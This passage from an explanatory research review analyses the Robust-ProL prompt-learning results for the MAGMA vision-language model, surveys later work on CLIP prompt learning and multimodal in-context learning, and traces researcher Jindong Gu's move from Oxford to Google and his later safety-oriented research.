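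On base classes, the first ensemble comes close to Robust-ProL. It scores slightly higher on ImageNet-R (75.14% against 74.55%) and is level on sketches, but Robust-ProL is better on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A. On novel classes, Robust-ProL beats the better ensemble on every set, by 7 to 28 points, so averaging several predictions can't explain its advantage there. Using different sizes helps the ensembles a little on novel classes: the mixed-size ensemble beats the other by 2 to 7 points on the four strongly shifted sets.

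The paper lists Robust-ProL as needing the same computation as plain prompt learning, and both ensembles as needing three times as much. Its explanation is that the language model accounts for most of the computation and that all inputs are extended to a fixed length. This is fair for the paper's set-up, but part of the equality comes from the padding. Without padding, and with the token counts above, Robust-ProL's input would be about 11% longer. The image encoder also processes 1.9 times as many pixels. *ADEM-VL* (2024) avoids similar extra computation in another multi-scale design by encoding the image once and pooling the features to get coarser versions.

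The order of the input also affects how much compute is needed. Plain prompt learning puts the 1,024 context vectors before the image, so a system can process them once, store the result and reuse it for every image. Robust-ProL puts the image first, so the language model has to process all 1,024 vectors again for each image. In a system that reuses stored results, Robust-ProL would need several times as much compute per image as plain prompt learning, though it would still take less compute to train than three prompts.

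### One model, one draw and one run

Gu and colleagues say their study is limited by its use of one model, one draw of classes and photographs, and one training run. They leave open whether using several image sizes would help other vision-language models. They also note that accuracy on novel classes may depend on how closely those classes happen to resemble the base classes.

The ensemble results suggest that relying on a single training run is a serious problem. An ensemble of three prompts that differed only in their random seed scored almost 11 points higher on ImageNet-R than the one reported run. If the three had made nearly the same predictions, averaging them would have changed little. On ImageNet-A, the ensemble scored five points lower than the single prompt, perhaps because that prompt came from a lucky run. Gaps of two or three points between methods therefore mean little, but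 the gains of 21 to 33 points on novel classes are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

### Prompt learning for CLIP since 2023

Learned prompts for CLIP now match or slightly beat zero-shot accuracy on novel classes. Over the usual 11 datasets, zero-shot CLIP averages about 74% and CoOp about 63%. Chen and colleagues list 71.69% for CoCoOp, 75.14% for MaPLe and 78.12% for their own method, GAPL. MaPLe adds learned vectors to both of CLIP's encoders. GAPL adjusts the class texts using statistics of the image's overall appearance. When classifying, it also blends the learned text features with features from fixed, hand-written templates in a 70:30 ratio. Robust-ProL does not tie its learned prompt to a hand-written one.

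The margins over zero-shot CLIP are small compared with the differences between papers' results for the same method. *PERL* (2026) lists MaPLe at 72.30%, two points below zero-shot CLIP instead of one above. Sharifdeen and colleagues got 68.32% when they reran CoOp, five points more than the usual figure. *ProCAP* (2026) gives firmer evidence, with a mean of 77.61% over three seeds and a standard deviation of 0.31.

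Training can still be unstable, though. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid and colleagues ran PromptSRC, another of these methods, on PE-Core. Accuracy fell back to chance in 20 training runs, and 14 of those failed again on a second attempt. Their alternative avoids the problem by using a trained classifier for base classes and the plain zero-shot text for novel ones. Its harmonic mean of base and novel accuracy is 87.8%, compared with 88.2% for PromptSRC. The same split would have suited MAGMA, since the list of candidate labels already shows whether a test uses base or novel classes.

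A learned prompt can match zero-shot accuracy and still give less reliable confidence scores. Sharifdeen and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On novel classes, the error was 4.43% for zero-shot CLIP, 5.76% for MaPLe and 12.45% for CoOp, which was overconfident. Adding two penalty terms to CoOp's training reduced its error to 4.79%. The MAGMA study reports only accuracy, so it can't show whether Robust-ProL has this problem.

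Progress on distribution-shifted images has been slower. Zero-shot CLIP averages 57.2% accuracy across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Training on 16 photographs per ImageNet class raises the average to 59.3% with CoOp and 61.1% with GAPL. Changing the encoder makes far more difference. The classifier from *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* averages 58.5% with CLIP's features and 82.8% with those of the larger PE-Core-L.

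Another option is to train on more than one kind of image. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2026), in *Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, trained prompts on three visual styles and tested them on a fourth. Their method penalises prompts that help the model identify the style, and it raised average accuracy from CoOp's 82.3% to 84.5%. It needs labelled images in several styles, while Gu's support set contained only photographs. Khoee and colleagues did not test novel classes.

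### Several image sizes in newer models

Nobody seems to have published a test of Robust-ProL's central idea, putting several sizes of one image in the input, on shifted images with a newer VLM. In the closest method, from *MuRF* (2026), Zou, Cai and colleagues pass an image through a frozen encoder at several resolutions and combine the features, which improves results on a range of vision tasks. They worked mainly with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, but also with SigLIP2, a CLIP-style model. *MRD* (2025) reports that combining resolutions beats using a single one when a VLM answers questions about high-resolution images. The difficulty in that task is finding small details, which is quite different from recognising a sketch.

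*PPOM* (2026) tests a related idea on learned prompts for CLIP. CLIP's encoder cuts an image into a grid of patches, and PPOM combines results from several shifted grids. This required no retraining and raised the average harmonic mean of base and novel accuracy for CoOp and three later methods. Several views of one image can therefore help a learned prompt even when all the views are the same size.

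A fair repeat of the 2023 experiment would give the single-size and three-size versions the same number of visual tokens. The 2023 test didn't do this, because three copies at 384 pixels produce more tokens than one copy at each size. The same image size also produces different numbers of visual tokens in different models, so *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) counts the tokens directly. A repeat would also need to control for padding. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark, *Res-Bench* (2025), showed that padding an image can change a VLM's accuracy without adding any information.

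## Gu's path to Google and his later research

Jindong Gu was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford when the MAGMA study came out in April 2023, but his contact with Google researchers goes back to at least 2021.

### From Munich to Google

Gu received his PhD from the University of Munich in 2022, under Volker Tresp, and worked in Philip Torr's group at Oxford in 2023. These dates come from a biography for a summer school at Universidad Católica San Pablo in Peru. Qin lists him on her CV among her former students and interns, as a Munich PhD student who went on to Oxford. She was a research scientist at Google Research in New York from 2020 to 2023.

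In November 2021 Gu gave a talk at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, according to his *Invited Talks* page. He discussed how vision transformers, image models that divide a picture into patches, perform when someone alters individual patches. In 2022 Gu, Tresp and Qin published a paper on the same question at ECCV, a computer-vision conference.

Gu gave a talk for A*STAR, the Singapore research agency, in July 2023. The announcement, *Reliable Visual Perception by Gu Jindong* (2023), describes him as an Oxford postdoc and lists past work and internships at Siemens, Tencent, Microsoft Research and Google Research, without dates. Qin's CV lists Gu as a PhD student, so the Google internship probably fell between 2020 and 2022.

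Two later sources list Gu as working at Google. Oxford's undated staff page describes him as a Senior Researcher who also works part-time at Google as a Faculty Researcher. The summer-school biography, for an August 2025 lecture, gives his positions as Senior Research Scientist at Google and Senior Research Fellow at Oxford. According to the biography, he previously worked on the Gemini Safety team at DeepMind and has since moved to a team named CAIR, where he works on the reliability and robustness of AI agents.

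None of these sources gives the date he joined Google. He most likely joined between July 2023 and April 2025, when dblp lists him as an author of ShieldGemma 2, Google's model for screening images. But a paper from July 2025 still gives only Oxford as his affiliation, so his papers don't settle the date. The sources show no change of post in 2026, though his list of talks stops at October 2025.

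The MAGMA paper therefore shows that Gu collaborated with Google researchers before he took a job there. No source says that the paper led to the job, and the internship and the 2022 paper with Qin are at least as plausible a connection.

### Eleven ways to adapt a model

In his main follow-up studies, Gu took up the paper's questions about prompts and examples but did not test Robust-ProL again. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 ways of fitting a VLM to a task, including full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight; soft prompts, which are learned vectors like those in the MAGMA study; LoRA, which learns compact changes to the weights; and several kinds of adapter.

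The researchers used CLIP-BART, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a small language model, and a variant with a different language model. The four datasets covered questions about images (VQAv2 and GQA), reasoning about pairs of images (NLVR²) and captions. They tested the models on 96 image corruptions, made up of 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital effects at five strengths each, plus a blank white image. They also altered the text in 87 ways, from typing errors to translation into another language and back.

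Their measure was relative robustness,

$$RR = 1 - \frac{P_I - P_O}{P_I} = \frac{P_O}{P_I},$$

where $P_I$ is performance on the original test and $P_O$ performance on the damaged one. This is the share of accuracy kept, not Taori and colleagues' measure of the same name.

Damaged text hurt performance more than damaged images did. On VQAv2, full fine-tuning scored 66.75% and kept 84.9% of that score with damaged images, but only 73.7% with damaged questions. A single adapter scored 65.35% and kept 85.8% with damaged images and 77.6% with damaged questions. Chen, Gu and colleagues conclude that adapters can be more robust than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy, though no method did best in every case.

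Converting the ratios back into accuracies changes part of this. The adapter is ahead on damaged questions, by 50.7% to 49.2%, but full fine-tuning is slightly ahead on damaged images, by 56.6% to 56.0%, despite its lower relative robustness. Training on more data also lowered relative robustness, but it raised original accuracy, so accuracy on damaged inputs could have stayed level or improved.

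Soft prompts scored 44% to 47% on VQAv2, about 20 points below the other methods, and about 50% on NLVR², where every question has two possible answers. The researchers left out the soft prompts' robustness scores on the three datasets where accuracy was this low. Longer prompts raised performance on all four datasets but did not reliably raise relative robustness. The MAGMA prompt did much better, but its task only required choosing among eight class names.

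When a blank white image replaced the real one, the adapted models kept more than half of their accuracy on all three tasks that include text. This means little for NLVR², where guessing alone would achieve the same, but it shows that the models could answer many VQAv2 and GQA questions from the wording.

### A survey of prompting

*A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering on Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2023) reviews the wider field. Its ten authors also included Beirami, Qin, Tresp and Torr. The survey covers models that turn images and text into text, models like CLIP that match images with text, and models that generate images. It divides prompts into soft and hard prompts. Hard prompts consist of readable text and include instructions, in-context examples, retrieved examples and chain-of-thought prompts, which are used to get a model to produce intermediate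 steps.

The survey also adds to the confusion over MAGMA's specification by listing it among models that use a vision transformer as the image encoder. The main version of MAGMA uses a convolutional network, an older design.

For each type of model, the survey covers prompting methods, applications and responsible use. The MAGMA paper does not cover responsible use, which became central to Gu's later talks.

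### Do models use the example images?

Nobody tested whether the photographs or the class names mattered more in MAGMA's in-context examples. Chen, Han and colleagues, including Gu and Qin, ran that kind of test on other models in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023). The study, which appeared at the WACV conference in 2025, tested seven models from the OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS families, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on question answering, visual reasoning and captioning.

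Removing the images from the examples, or replacing them with blank ones, hardly changed the results, but removing the image in the test question cut performance by up to half on question answering and almost to nothing on captioning. The text in the examples mattered much more than their images. Replacing the example answers with random words cut performance nearly to zero. Wrong answers did little damage if they came from the same question asked about another image, because a wrong number, for example, still shows that the answer should be a number.

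The researchers attribute this partly to the models' design. In Flamingo-style models, the layers that bring in visual information connect each piece of text only to the image just before it. Information from the example images therefore reaches the test question only through the example text. But Qwen-VL and MAGMA don't have this restriction, and Qwen-VL behaved similarly, so the design can't be the whole cause.

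Choosing examples with similar images still usually raised question-answering accuracy over random examples, by up to about three points. Most of that gain remained when the researchers then deleted the images, because similar images tend to come with relevant text. The team's method, MMICES, first selects candidates by image and then ranks them by text. With eight examples on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, OpenFlamingo-9B scored 41.6% with random examples, 43.9% with examples chosen by image and 45.6% with MMICES.

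This fits the suggestion that MAGMA struggled with shifted images because its examples were poorly matched, since in classification the text of a well-matched example is the answer. Removing the photographs from MAGMA's prompts and leaving only the class names would have shown whether the photographs mattered for anything beyond choosing the examples.

### Tasks that need the example images

The 2023 result left open whether models couldn't use example images or didn't need to. *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrueMICL, a dataset of 860 samples in seven tasks, to distinguish these possibilities. In one task, each image shows a clock whose hands point at two numbers, and the answer is their product. The question doesn't give the rule, so the model has to work it out from example clocks and answers.

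The table shows average accuracy over the seven tasks, in per cent. All the columns after the first use four examples.

| Model | No examples | Examples without images | Random examples | Retrieved examples | DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.38 | 41.00 | 77.67 | 79.71 | 83.00 |
| Idefics3 | 25.95 | 29.05 | 41.95 | 43.43 | 48.67 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.00 | 27.86 | 44.62 | 47.05 | 52.81 |

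Adding images to the examples raised accuracy by 37 points for Qwen2-VL and by 13 and 17 points for the other two models. The paper describes the benefit of random examples as limited, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen2-VL's score. On VQAv2, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% with no examples, 78.7% with text-only examples and 79.1% with full ones. The earlier finding therefore resulted partly from the choice of tests, because a model that can answer from the test image alone gains little from examples.

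TrueMICL isn't a perfect test either. Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the Sudoku task with no examples, and on the clock task the example images added only about three points.

DARA, in the last column, is the team's attempt to make models pay more attention to images. A language model computes a matrix of attention scores $S$, which determine how much each token draws on the others. DARA replaces it with

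$$S' = SF, \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(f),$$

where $f$ holds a learned factor for each image's tokens. In the paper's pseudocode, the scores for text stay as they were. A factor above 1 strengthens the pull of an image wherever its original score is positive. With five images and 32 attention heads in the model's first layer, there are 160 factors to learn, compared with millions of numbers in MAGMA's prompt. Everything else stays frozen. In the team's illustration, the share of attention on images rose from 28% to 46.7%.

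DARA trains on 30 examples per task, so comparing it with LoRA, which trained on the same examples, is fairer than comparing it with random examples. DARA beat LoRA by about three to four points on average. The gain is modest, but the averages come from three runs, and DARA did better on all three models. DARA made little difference on standard datasets, as expected if those tests don't need the example images.

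Other groups have continued this work. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) cites the 2025 study and proposes another way of adjusting attention. In their October 2026 study of images that contradict a model's expectations, Wang, Wu and colleagues found that 16 examples raised scores by 9.7 to 30.3 points in all five model families they tested at around 30 billion parameters. The examples also shifted the models' attention from cues about the kind of animal to cues about its legs. Small models, however, gave similar results when the researchers shuffled the example labels, which suggests that they made little use of the examples' content. The models in the 2023 study were small by this standard, so their size may have contributed to its result.

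### From reliable perception to agents

Gu's stated aims changed over the same period. A*STAR's 2023 announcement describes his goal as "Reliable AI", meaning models that are explainable, robust and efficient. That year he gave talks titled "Reliable Visual Perception" in Singapore, in Toronto and at Tsinghua University. The abstract for the Singapore talk covers natural variations and deliberate attacks, and lists prompting among the ways of training or using a model that affect robustness. The MAGMA study is part of this work on reliability.

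In April 2024, Gu gave his first listed talk on "Responsible Generative AI" and released a single-author paper, *Responsible Generative AI: What to Generate and What Not*. He gave more talks on the subject through 2025. His summer-school lecture covered detecting harmful requests to image generators, removing inappropriate content as a model generates an image, and tracing where a problematic image came from. It also covered images that mislead VLMs or bypass their safety training.

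Gu's emphasis changed, but he had already worked on deliberate attacks before the MAGMA study. Many of his papers are about inputs that make models fail, and others are about detecting or preventing such failures. The kinds of failure he studied widened from wrong class names to include harmful output.

His 2025 papers extend this to agents, which use a language model to plan and take actions. They cover planning, the use of software tools, tests on simulated websites, and whether one participant can manipulate the decisions of a group of agents. He also kept working with his co-authors from 2023. He co-wrote a paper with Beirami on how agents refine their answers, and *Flaw or Artifact?* with Qin, which examines whether language models' sensitivity to prompt wording is a real weakness or a result of how researchers evaluate the models.

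### His statement on existential safety

Gu has an undated profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It lists his affiliation as Oxford and Google. Asked why he cares about AI existential safety, he writes that responsible development is "crucial for safeguarding humanity's future". He also mentions public trust, transparency and accountability, but doesn't describe how AI might threaten human survival. His example of relevant research, responsible text-to-image generation, concerns harmful content more than loss of control over AI.

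Gu and colleagues motivate the MAGMA paper by practical use, where the images a model is given will probably differ from the few in its support set. They make no argument about existential risk. The benchmark of adaptation methods goes slightly further, giving self-driving cars and clinical diagnosis as examples of uses where wrong decisions could do serious harm.
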